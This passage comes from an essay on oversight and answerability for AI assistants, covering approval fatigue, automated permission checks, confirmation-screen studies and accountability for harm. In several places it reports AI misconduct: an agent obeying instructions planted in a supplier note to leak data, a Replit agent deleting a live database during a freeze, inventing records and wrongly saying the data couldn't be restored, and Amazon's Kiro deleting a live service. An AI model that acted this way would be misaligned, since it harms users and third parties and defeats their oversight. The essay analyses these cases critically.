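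### How approving wears people out

The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied describe the same decline. A third of those surveyed said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the worry faded because the requests kept looking alike. Another thought having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

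In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user is trying to get her own work done while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate, safe and appropriate, and the information she needs arrives faster than she can read it. As the agent gets better, she gets less practice at the task herself, so she is least prepared to step in when it goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in industrial plants in 1983.

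The argument combines a short-term effect with a long-term one, and the evidence for the first is stronger. Someone who has stopped reading prompts by the end of an afternoon may read them again the next morning. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for lasting damage partly on studies of other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Still, a leader who hasn't read students' emails for a year could plausibly have lost some of her feel for which ones are urgent.

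Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent acts and needs them to authorise each step as it goes. They are replying to the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. The most visible adaptation so far is that people approve steps faster. This may be rational for a programmer who keeps backups and can undo most mistakes, but the leader can't undo a refusal so easily once the student has read it.

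Approvals from tired users can also be misleading. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers who treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well may end up training it to write confident summaries that tired people approve without checking. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference. The leader may have allowed forty refusals without reading any of them, so her assistant shouldn't conclude that she likes turning students away.

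Mitchell and colleagues recommend remedies including breaks, rotating people between tasks, and having someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's actions approve them. An organisation could do all of this, but the leader has nobody to take over from her, and every refusal benefits her by freeing half an hour of her week. Fewer and better-timed prompts would probably help her more.

### Letting software approve

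Anthropic's remedy was to ask users for approval less often. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have used the automated check by default. The check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When it blocks one, the assistant looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the check would also become the default in most Claude apps from the following week, for new sessions on the same three plans. The figures it had published covered only Claude Code.

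Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the automated check. This wasn't an experiment, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm. But the result is consistent with the study with paid testers. The automated check seems to be better at stopping dangerous commands than an ordinary user clicking through prompts.

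The check may not be better than a careful reviewer. In March, Anthropic conceded that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action properly, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Besides stopping dangerous actions, approval prompts can give a user occasions to decide, even if she wastes most of them. An automated check takes those occasions away. It could pass all nine of the week's refusals to students and be right each time by its own standard, because a polite email that declines a meeting isn't destructive and the leader did ask her assistant to handle her mail. Safety and responsibility conflicted in a similar way in Faas and colleagues' drone experiment, where the drone was safest with the people who felt least responsible for it.

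Some users keep the decision for themselves when other people are involved. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineering manager at a health technology company who says he uses the automated check in every session. But he has set it not to approve emails and other messages to people, because he doesn't like Claude acting on his behalf when he is communicating with someone. The stories are promotional, but his rule is sensible, and it would have given the leader a chance to see the student's request.

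### Whether the decision moves or disappears

Defenders of automated approval can say that the user still decides, only earlier, when she chooses what the assistant may do and accepts or rejects its plan. These may even be better times to decide, since programmers push back on plans much more often than on single steps. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, says that when he turned on the automated mode himself, he knew what it did, and "if it went wrong that was on me." Likewise, a leader who lets her assistant decline journalists but has it forward every student's message to her has made a decision about her students that she can defend to them, even though she doesn't approve the individual replies.

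But many users never make such a choice. As Vonk also says, a default applies to everyone who never thought about it. And people who can decide in advance may put it off. Yan compared three ways of supervising the simulated day. One group approved every action. The second had a model that allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. The third set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

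| How participants supervised | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Automated review first | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Set their own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and when the prompt came they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. When asked, 17 of 23 let the assistant read private messages, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that had to approve every action. Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected, but Yan's experiment can't show why they approved more. All three groups felt about equally in control.

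The result should be read with some caution because no real money or messages were involved, and Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, though the pattern was similar among those assigned at random. Also, not every approval was a mistake. All 31 participants in the group with rules who were asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm a flight said yes, and many people would welcome that call.

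Even so, the experiment supports the more pessimistic view. Most participants put off the decision when they set their rules, then approved the action when the assistant asked. If software also answers the prompts, the user may never decide anything.

Which view is right seems to depend on whether the user could have said beforehand what her settings would mean for someone like the student. A leader who could have said so is answerable for the refusal much as if she had approved it. A leader who left the default on still owes the student an answer, because she could have changed it. But she can truthfully tell him only that she never looked at the settings, which is not much of an answer.

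Removing the prompts reduces a user's answerability less than it might seem to. A user who refuses one in twenty dangerous commands wasn't making many decisions by clicking. She loses the few steps she would have stopped to think about, and she can keep those by reserving them for herself in advance, as the engineering manager did with his messages.

### The moral crumple zone

Asking people to approve steps they can't properly check also risks blaming them unfairly. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. She found that responsibility could fall on a person who had only limited control over the system. Her term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to an account of her work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple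 zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators made mistakes, but the control panel also misled them. A valve had stuck open, and they thought it was shut because of a light that showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

An approval prompt can mislead a user in a similar way and then leave a record that counts against her. Suppose a programmer answers her sixtieth prompt of the afternoon and allows a command that deletes a customer's data. The provider can truthfully say that she approved it. But if her assistant had interrupted her every minute and described the command in terms few people would understand, her click is poor evidence that she decided to delete the data. Mitchell and colleagues complain that oversight now falls almost entirely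 on users, whom companies tell to double-check everything without giving them the means to do it.

Not everyone who signs or clicks without looking is in a crumple zone. The two lawyers in the Kansas case who hadn't read the brief could have, and nothing about its format stopped them. Their junior colleague comes closer to being in one, because his superiors had arranged the work so that he was not supposed to check it. The judge's treatment of him would suit many users too. He had to explain himself, and she found that he had fallen short, but she put more of the blame on the people who had set the conditions.

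Automated approval could make crumple zones smaller, since nobody can hold an approval against a user who never gave one. It could also make them larger if companies still treat her as the one in charge. One of the engineers in Vorwerck's customer stories says, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That is fair because he is talking about his most sensitive work, which he still checks by hand. It would be much harsher to blame a user for a step she never saw, though she may still have to answer for letting her assistant take it.

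The leader saw only a number and two buttons. The student can fairly ask her why she lets replies to her students go out a dozen at a time. He should also be able to ask the provider why its prompt didn't tell her that one of the replies was for him.

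## When to ask for confirmation and what to show

If the prompt had mentioned the student, the leader might have stopped to read his message. But the assistant would save her no work if it asked her about every message, and if it never asked, she would have to hear about its refusals from the people affected. Designers have to decide how often an assistant should ask, about which actions, and what to show the user when it does.

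### Checks that save time

Most agents work through a whole task and let the user check the result at the end. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, look for the schedule of checks that takes the least time. They first watched eight people supervise agents on jobs such as booking a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most of them looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. Then they told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said that checking every step would be worse than doing the job by hand.

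The model puts this routine into a formula. Suppose the user knows that everything up to step i is right, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to a correct finish is

T(i, j) = c + P · V(j) + Σ q(m) · [ (m − i) d + f + (j − m + 1) r + V(m − 1) ]

Here c is the time the check takes, and P is the chance that every step since step i is right. V(j) is the expected time for the rest of the task after step j, with the best schedule of later checks, and it is zero once the task is finished. The sum runs over each step m from i + 1 to j, and q(m) is the chance that the first mistake happens at step m. If it does, the user inspects m − i steps to find it, which takes time d per step, and spends time f explaining how to fix it. She then waits while the assistant redoes steps m to j, which takes time r per step, and carries on from step m − 1, the last one she knows is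 right. In the full model, all these times and chances can differ from step to step. A computer finds the best schedule by working backwards from the end of the task.

Zhou and colleagues tested such schedules with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited a picture and played the cooking game Overcooked. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Most participants (81%) preferred the extra checks. These checks cut task time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and by only 2% when it came halfway through, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

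The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the extra checks, because every trial contained a mistake. Based on the reliability figures the researchers used, about a third of real runs would have had no mistakes, and stopping to check those runs would only add time.

### A task with two steps

Suppose the leader's assistant first decides which of the week's requests to accept and which to decline, then sends the replies. Each step succeeds with probability p, and c, d and r all equal 1. The calculation omits the time to explain a correction, as the paper's algorithm does, because someone has to explain it no matter when the mistake is found.

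Suppose p = 0.9 and the leader checks once, at the end. That check adds 1 to the expected total T, and 81% of the time nothing more is needed. In 10% of cases the sorting was wrong, so she inspects one step, waits for the assistant to redo both, and starts over, which adds T again. In the remaining 9% only the sending went wrong, so she inspects two steps, waits for one, and checks the redone step, which adds 1.33 on average. This gives T = 1 + 0.1(3 + T) + 0.09(3 + 1.33), so T is about 1.88. If she checks after each step instead, T = 1 + 0.9(1.33) + 0.1(2 + T), so T is about 2.67.

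| Reliability of each step | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.5 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 99% | 1.08 | 2.06 |

These figures assume that she keeps to the same schedule after a mistake. The schedules take the same time when each step is about 62% reliable, and the single check is quicker when reliability is higher.

The same is true of longer tasks. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues found that the schedule that minimised time had a check after nearly every step when reliability was 70% or lower, but only one check, at the end, when it was 99%. Minimising time therefore gives the user less to do as the assistant improves, until she only looks at the finished result. That is fine for a shopping cart, which she can still empty before she pays, but it works less well for mail, because the student will have read his refusal before she checks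 it.

### Adding harm to the formula

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that time is the only cost in their model, although a mistake can also send an email to the wrong person or permanently delete a file. They suggest that later versions could include other costs and make some checks compulsory. The two-step task gives a rough idea of what would change.

Suppose the assistant does harm H, measured in the same units as the leader's time, each time it sends badly sorted replies. A check between the sorting and the sending prevents that harm. (A slip in the sending itself does the same harm under either schedule, because the model's checks come after a step, not before it.) At 90% reliability, the extra check adds 0.79 to the expected time. Without it, the assistant sends badly sorted replies 0.11 times per task on average, so the check is worth making if H is more than 0.79 divided by 0.11,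 or about 7.

If one unit is ten seconds, that is just over a minute. At 99% reliability the threshold rises to 97 units, or about 16 minutes, and at 99.9% to nearly three hours. A student who is turned away loses half an hour of supervision. If his time counts as much as hers, the leader should look at the sorted requests even when her assistant gets each step right 99% of the time. The calculation also suggests that she should look just before the step she can't take back.

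Even with a harm term, for any fixed harm there is some reliability at which the check stops being worth the leader's time. Making the check compulsory amounts to setting H so high that the check is worth her time at any realistic reliability. That may be better when the harm falls on someone else, because otherwise the leader decides how many seconds of her own time the student's half hour is worth, and she saves time by setting the figure low.

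The reliability figure can also be misleading. An assistant that sorts 99% of all mail correctly may do much worse with mail from students, who write at short notice and put the important part late in the message. The model can account for this if someone enters a lower figure for those requests. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a task with four unreliable steps in the middle, the best schedule put more checks there. But the model also assumes that a user who looks at a mistake always recognises it, and people who answer many prompts often don't. If the leader catches only half the mistakes she looks at, the harm has to be about twice as large to justify the check.

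If the leader reads the student's request and lets the refusal stand, she has decided to refuse him and can tell him why. The formula treats her check as wasted time because it found no mistake. Whether the check is worth ten seconds depends on what she owes him, which she can't work out from an estimate of the assistant's reliability.

### Rules for choosing which actions need a prompt

Designers mostly rely on written rules instead of calculating a schedule. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a paper about a research prototype for supervising agents, gives one such rule. The agent needs approval for anything irreversible, harmful or impactful, such as sending an email, submitting a form or buying something. It doesn't need approval to type an ordinary search. When unsure, it should ask. Under this rule, the leader would get a prompt for every reply.

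*SteerBench-Work* (2026), which tests how well models decide when an agent may go ahead, uses a narrower rule. Asking is justified only when a step both makes something final and carries a material risk, for instance because it is destructive, costly, sensitive or external. This rule would spare programmers many prompts, but it would help the leader little if every email to another person counts as external.

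Other rules depend on where the agent is working. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientists who run large computations. By default, its agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they must ask before writing elsewhere in her home directory, because a change there could alter their own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a computing job, even if she has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The leader could use a similar exception for students, which would stay in force however many other prompts she turned off.

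*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single click can be high-risk if it confirms something destructive, so the size of a step is a poor guide to whether the system should ask for confirmation. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether the user can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong. The system blocks some actions, allows others without asking, and asks the user about the rest. If the categories are too coarse, the system holds up safe actions, and if they are too fine, they need ongoing maintenance.

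*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar division in OpenAI's agent Operator. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and declined the riskiest tasks. On sensitive sites such as email, it used a "watch mode" that required the user's active supervision. Supervising an assistant this closely may take users as much time as doing the task themselves.

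An assistant should ask a supervisor to confirm before refusing a student on her behalf, mainly because the student depends on her and she has a duty to supervise him. Judging the refusal only by its reversibility and stakes would understate the problem, since she can write to him again tomorrow and he has lost only half an hour. Checking whether the task required the action is also not enough. Yan notes that a user may want the assistant to ask before booking a ride to the airport, even if that is exactly what she requested.

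AI models left to their own judgment seem to give little weight to effects on others. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, many of them in pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the agent moved a picture to the Trash or deleted it permanently. The models chose to go ahead 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user hadn't asked for the action, and 17 to 63 points less often when the action was irreversible. When other people could see the result, the drop was at most 17 points, and some models showed no drop at all. The scenarios were invented, and those about visibility covered only three kinds of situation, so the exact figures may not carry over to real mail.

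All ten models also asked the user less often when they had to carry out a task with tools than when they only judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of judgments but only 4.2% of the tasks it carried out. The two settings differed in several ways, so the reason isn't clear. When Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit written rule, they decided correctly at least 97% of the time. The leader would therefore do better to write "Ask me before you turn down a thesis student" among her agenda's points of referral than to rely on the assistant to work it out.

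She should also test whether the software follows its approval settings, because a setting's name is not enough to go on. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. It found that the Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes let a model approve an action without telling the user. In one case, the chatbot created an email draft this way. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool completely. Such products change quickly, so this may no longer be true.

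### Harmless steps that complete something forbidden

A rule applied to one action at a time can miss a danger created by earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks the user for permission to send the file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the user has approved the auditor, and the file's name is unremarkable. She cannot tell from the confirmation prompt that the file contains data she said not to send.

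This could happen to the leader even without an attacker. Suppose she has forbidden her assistant to send unpublished results outside the group. It puts together a progress note for her funder from the group's shared files, one of which contains a student's unpublished result. Then it asks whether to send the note to the funder's office, which she writes to every month.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A separate program records what the agent actually does, without relying on the agent's own account. When the agent makes a new file out of old ones, the program treats the new file as descended from all of them, even if it uses only a little of each. The screen follows four principles:

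- It repeats the user's restriction in her own words.
- It names the exact action, file and recipient, taken from the record.
- It states in one place what the action and the earlier steps add up to. In the example, the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
- It links each claim to the recorded events behind it, and shows any gap in the record as a gap.

The screen doesn't tell the user that the action breaks her rule. She has to compare the two and decide.

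To test the screen, the researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about whether to approve an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
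| The user's restriction and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The ledger and the full log contained the same facts and differed only in how the screen arranged them. After statistical adjustment, the ledger did better by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The arrangement may well help, but this study doesn't establish that it does. The ledger had no advantage on violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

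The ledger was quicker to use than the log but took twice as long as an ordinary prompt, so the leader had time to use it for only a few actions. Hossain and colleagues also warn that in real use unsafe requests would be much rarer than in the study, and people would get used to approving requests.

Hossain and colleagues also tested the recording program on its own by having it block actions without asking anyone. Two small AI models carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacks without the program, and in 6 and 7 with it. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120 when the program was used. Software can therefore enforce a clear restriction such as "summary totals only" fairly well without the user. They suggest that people are most useful where the record is incomplete. One could add cases where the record is complete but the user has never decided what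 she wants, such as whether a journalist or a student should get Tuesday's free hour.

### Steps, plans and consequences

An assistant can ask the leader about the same refusals in different ways. On Monday it could show her a plan: "I'll decline meetings that can wait until after the 15th." On Wednesday it could show her a single step: "Decline this meeting on Thursday?" Or it could show her a consequence: "This would be the sixth student turned away this week. You have accepted four journalists."

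A prompt to confirm a single step is the easiest kind to build and to answer without thinking. It also wouldn't show the leader a pattern like the nine refusals to students.

She sees the plan before anybody has received a refusal, while she can still easily change her mind. But a plan can't cover what the assistant runs into later. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people asked a web agent whether a family would save money by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In 6 of 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the people involved noticed. Nobody reading the plan could have objected to the estimate, because the need for it arose later. People also changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing some results.

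The consequence is closest to what the student will ask about. If the leader clicks "Allow" under that sentence, she can't later say she didn't know students were losing out. But someone has to choose which consequences the assistant reports. The ledger tracks files, so it wouldn't show a run of refusals unless a designer also had it count refusals by type of sender.

A statement of consequences can also be wrong, and a confident one may discourage users from checking it. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this and want researchers to test whether people catch false summaries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work that anticipates attacks in which the reviewer sees a summary designed to look harmless.

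For the leader, a sensible mixture might be to approve a plan at the start of the week, be told when one group is getting many of the refusals, and see individual replies only if they turn down a student. None of these studies tested such a mixture, but it would take her a few minutes a week and show her the refusals she is most likely to have to explain.

### Displays that make people too sure

A better display can help people find mistakes but also make them overconfident when they miss one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether a web agent's answers were correct. For half the answers, participants saw an ordinary trace of the agent's actions. For the rest, they also saw a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met, unmet or unknown, with the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence.

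When participants recognised a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the old. But when they mistook a wrong answer for a right one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. With only 12 participants, these estimates are rough, and the speed difference is statistically compatible with no effect.

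The green ticks may be part of the reason. If the agent's trace wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display still ticked it. The ledger avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the agent's account of itself. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed. A leader who sees ticks beside "checked calendar", "compared priorities" and "replied politely" might feel sure that the student got a fair hearing, even though the ticks mean only that the assistant reported doing these things.

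Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found similar overconfidence among 36 people who used a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't catch. Participants had been told that the tests covered only basic functions, but they missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had found and fixed the defect.

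People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better sign, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they dealt with the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. They also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks they got right. So an assistant will probably learn little by asking "Are you sure?" Asking "What did you check?" might be more useful, and the student could reasonably ask the leader the same question.

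Obvious failures made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its tests. When a faultless task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect, they caught 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they fit most people's experience of their own attention. A leader who has just had a complaint from one student will probably read the next refusal carefully, but after a few good ones she may again stop reading them.

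## Who must answer when the assistant departs from the user's instructions

Even a group leader who read every prompt would miss some mistakes, because an assistant can do something she told it not to do. Suppose her assistant sends a journalist an unpublished result from a student in her group. Researchers at a rival laboratory read the journalist's article, repeat the work and publish first. The student wants someone to answer for this, but who should do so depends partly on what went wrong, which he doesn't know yet.

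### Four situations

Baum and colleagues sort such cases into four situations. In one, the leader wrote a reasonable agenda and inspected the log carefully, but the harm happened anyway. Perhaps she let the assistant share drafts only with members of her group, and the university's directory still listed a postdoc who had left the week before to become a journalist. She is strictly answerable, so she owes the student an answer even though she wasn't at fault. She can show him her instructions and tell him what she checked, and he has no grounds to blame her.

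In another case, the leader was careless. Either she never mentioned unpublished work in her agenda, or she hadn't opened the log, which showed that the assistant had already sent out two drafts. She has to answer for both the leak and her neglect, and she is to blame unless she has an excuse.

The assistant may also fail to follow a clear agenda. Baum and colleagues distinguish software that never properly takes up an instruction, for example because it drops the end of a long agenda, from software that takes it up and then acts against it. The provider has to answer for both, since users don't design the software. It also has to answer for a log that nobody could reasonably read. If the assistant recorded the first two leaks somewhere in four thousand lines of code, the leader is hardly at fault for missing them. Whether the provider is to blame depends on how careful it was, and sometimes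 there may be no clear fault.

| What happened | Who answers | For what | Does blame follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm despite a reasonable agenda | The user | The harm, and the care she took | No |
| The user was careless | The user | The harm, and what she left out or didn't check | Yes, unless she has an excuse |
| The system didn't follow a reasonable agenda | The provider, and usually the user as well | The provider for how the system works, the user for relying on it | Only for the provider, and only if it was careless |
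| Several users or agents were involved | Baum and colleagues leave this open | | |

It can be hard to tell bad luck from carelessness. Once the draft is out, anyone can see which line the agenda should have contained. Two leaders might write identical agendas, but only one might have a postdoc who becomes a journalist. Baum and colleagues accept that their approach doesn't eliminate this kind of luck, but they don't want people to treat a gap in an agenda as a fault just because something went wrong because of it. The fair test is what the leader could have known when she last revised her agenda. People who already know the outcome may find that test hard to apply.

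Baum and colleagues leave the remaining situation open because their account covers one person supervising one or more assistants. Kiener's conditions for strict answerability settle some simple cases. Suppose the leader's assistant and a collaborator's assistant rearrange a week of meetings, and the student loses his hour. Both users contributed to this, but the collaborator has no duty to supervise the student, so only the leader owes him an answer. If they supervised him jointly, both would owe him one. Longer chains are harder to settle. Tomašev and colleagues warn that when one agent passes work to another, which passes it to a third, a small misunderstanding can travel down the whole chain without any agent querying it. The conditions still apply, but it may be impossible to find out who contributed what.

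### One harm and two full answers

Both the leader and the provider can be answerable for the same leak, and Baum and colleagues hold that each is then answerable for all of it. Kiener draws the reason from Michael Zimmerman, who points out that someone else's involvement isn't an excuse. If the leader forgot to mention unpublished work, the failure of the provider's safeguards doesn't make her omission any smaller.

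Unlike an explanation, a payment from one party can reduce what another owes. If the leak cost the student £900 and the provider pays him £600, the leader owes him at most £300. But if the provider explains why its safeguards failed, the student still doesn't know why the leader trusted an assistant with his result.

The provider explains the software and the leader explains her decision to use it, but this does not divide answerability between them, because both explanations are about the same harm. Neither can tell the student that any part of the leak is no concern of theirs.

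This matters when he tries to get an answer. The leader tells him that the assistant malfunctioned and gives him the company's support address. The company replies that it can't discuss another customer's account, and that customers are responsible for their own settings. When he goes back to the leader, she says she has nothing to add.

If the leader and the company are both fully answerable, neither has given him an answer. The leader can send him to the company for facts she doesn't have, but she should first tell him what she told the assistant and why she relied on it. The company can protect her privacy and still tell him how its system handles instructions about confidential work and whether it knew of this fault. If responsibility came in shares, both replies might be reasonable, because neither party would owe him much until somebody had worked out the shares, and both would have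 an interest in prolonging that argument.

Baum and colleagues think the remaining question is a manageable one: in what order to ask people who all owe an answer. That seems a little optimistic, because a company with millions of customers has little to fear from one disappointed student. It would help if whoever he asked first had to seek the rest of the answer for him. Here he should ask the leader first, because she has the account, the contract and the log, while he has no dealings with the company.

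### A deleted database and a long outage

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe two cases in which a coding agent did something its user hadn't asked for. In one, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin spent twelve days in 2025 trying out an agent from the software company Replit. He had told it not to touch live data and had declared a freeze on changes. On the ninth day it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It also created over 4,000 fictitious user records. When Lemkin asked whether he could restore the data, the agent told him he couldn't, but he then restored it himself.

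Replit answered for this when its chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones, make it easier to undo changes, and add a mode in which the agent only plans. The agent seems to have failed to follow a clear instruction. Medsker and Virmani think the safeguards should have been there from the start, since an agent that ignores an instruction still can't use a permission it doesn't have. A product that makes programming easy will attract users who don't know they need to withdraw that permission, which weakens the argument that Lemkin should have done so himself. If the data had been lost for good, the people in the database could still have asked him why he gave an experimental agent access to it.

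In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. Kiro deleted the live system to rebuild it, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed this to "user error" because the engineer's permissions were too broad. Amazon required two people to approve such changes, but it had written that rule for human engineers and never extended it to agents.

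Amazon's explanation may well be true, but it covers only how the agent was able to delete the system, not why it chose deletion to fix a defect or why nobody had extended the rule. Because the engineer worked for Amazon, which also made the agent, the company was responsible for both the product and the permissions, and it chose to talk about the permissions. Medsker and Virmani see this as a moral crumple zone. Their account relies on an incident database and a blog, so it may omit facts favorable to the company.

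### Whether answerable users suit providers

Cases like Amazon's suggest an objection to keeping users answerable at all, which is that doing so benefits providers. If every harm is partly the customer's doing, a company can apologise less, pay less and leave its product as it is. Medsker and Virmani argue that compulsory human review often works as a "liability shield" in this way, because an organisation that can point to a review step has both a legal defence and somebody to blame.

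Ethically, holding the leader answerable does not make the provider any less answerable. But the objection is about what companies can get away with, and people tend to treat responsibility as a fixed amount, as Carro and Lagnado's participants did. Companies probably benefit from this habit at least sometimes by drawing attention to their users.

A better reply is that if users didn't have to answer, the student would face the company alone, without a contract or access to any records, and the leader would have no particular reason to help him. If she knows she will have to explain herself to him, she has a reason to demand records from the provider, and to change providers if she can't get them. Nobody seems to have tested whether users behave like this, and a single customer has little power over a large company. The reply also depends on keeping answerability separate from liability,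 because a leader who expects to pay for everything she admits will probably tell the student as little as she can.

The objection does show that it matters what each side must answer for. A fair division would make each side answer for what it could reasonably have changed. Baum and colleagues hold that the provider has its own duty to supply a system that people can oversee, whatever the user does. So the provider should make sure the assistant keeps to the limits a user sets, or tell her plainly where it can't. The provider should also warn her before changing how the assistant treats her mail, and reply to injured people who aren't its customers. The leader should tell the assistant what matters to the people who depend on her, read enough of the log to notice when they are losing out, and take away any work the assistant keeps getting wrong.

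Sometimes a third party must answer for part of what the assistant does. Baum and colleagues point out that employers and funders often dictate part of what a user can put in her agenda. If a university requires a student's assistant to share all drafts with its press office, the university should explain how the student's result reached a journalist.

A rough test is whether the leak would still have happened if the leader had done everything in her power to prevent it. If so, she can explain herself to the student briefly, but the provider or the university owes him a full explanation.

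### What a user needs in order to answer

The leader has to find out what happened before she can tell the student much. She needs a record that connects the email to her instructions, including when the assistant sent it, what it attached, which permission it used and what her agenda contained that day. Medsker and Virmani want agents to log the commands they actually run and the data they use, at the time they act, in a form nobody can alter later.

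Such a log would show whether the user had forgotten to forbid the email or the assistant had sent it despite her ban, which helps settle whether she or the provider is to blame. The provider usually keeps the log, so she would be in a stronger position with her own copy.

A log of actions doesn't explain why the assistant took them. She could ask the assistant, but Lemkin's agent was wrong about something as simple as whether he could restore his data, and an assistant's explanation of its own behaviour may be no more reliable. Baum and colleagues think reasons can faithfully explain what a system does only if its output responds robustly to those reasons. If the assistant reports that it sent the draft because the directory listed the recipient as a group member, someone can test this by removing the recipient's name from the directory and running the same request several times, since the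 output varies. If the assistant still sends the draft, the explanation was probably wrong.

To run this test after a complaint, she needs the same version of the model, which usually only the provider can supply. The results show only how the assistant tends to behave, and it may have acted unusually that day. They are still better evidence than the assistant's own account.

The people affected also have to be able to find her. The student knows where her office is, but many people who deal with an assistant don't know whose it is. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website on which AI agents hire people to run errands. In February 2026, an agent there sought someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "My human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona. If David had failed to turn up or pay, the person hired would have known only his first name.

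Baum and colleagues say the student has a power, in the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's sense. By asking the leader for her reasons, he obliges her to reply. But this power is useless to someone who can't find the user, or who never learns that an assistant was involved. If the assistant files away his request without replying, the student may assume that the leader is busy.

Baum and colleagues add that people need institutions that recognise their standing, and enough time and money to use it. Medsker and Virmani propose giving them access to the logs, a legally responsible person to approach, and a specialised body to judge complicated cases. Full access would be a bad idea for a personal assistant, because its logs contain many of other people's letters. The provider could instead pass a stranger's question on to the user, and reveal the user's identity only if she doesn't reply.

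### Signed mandates

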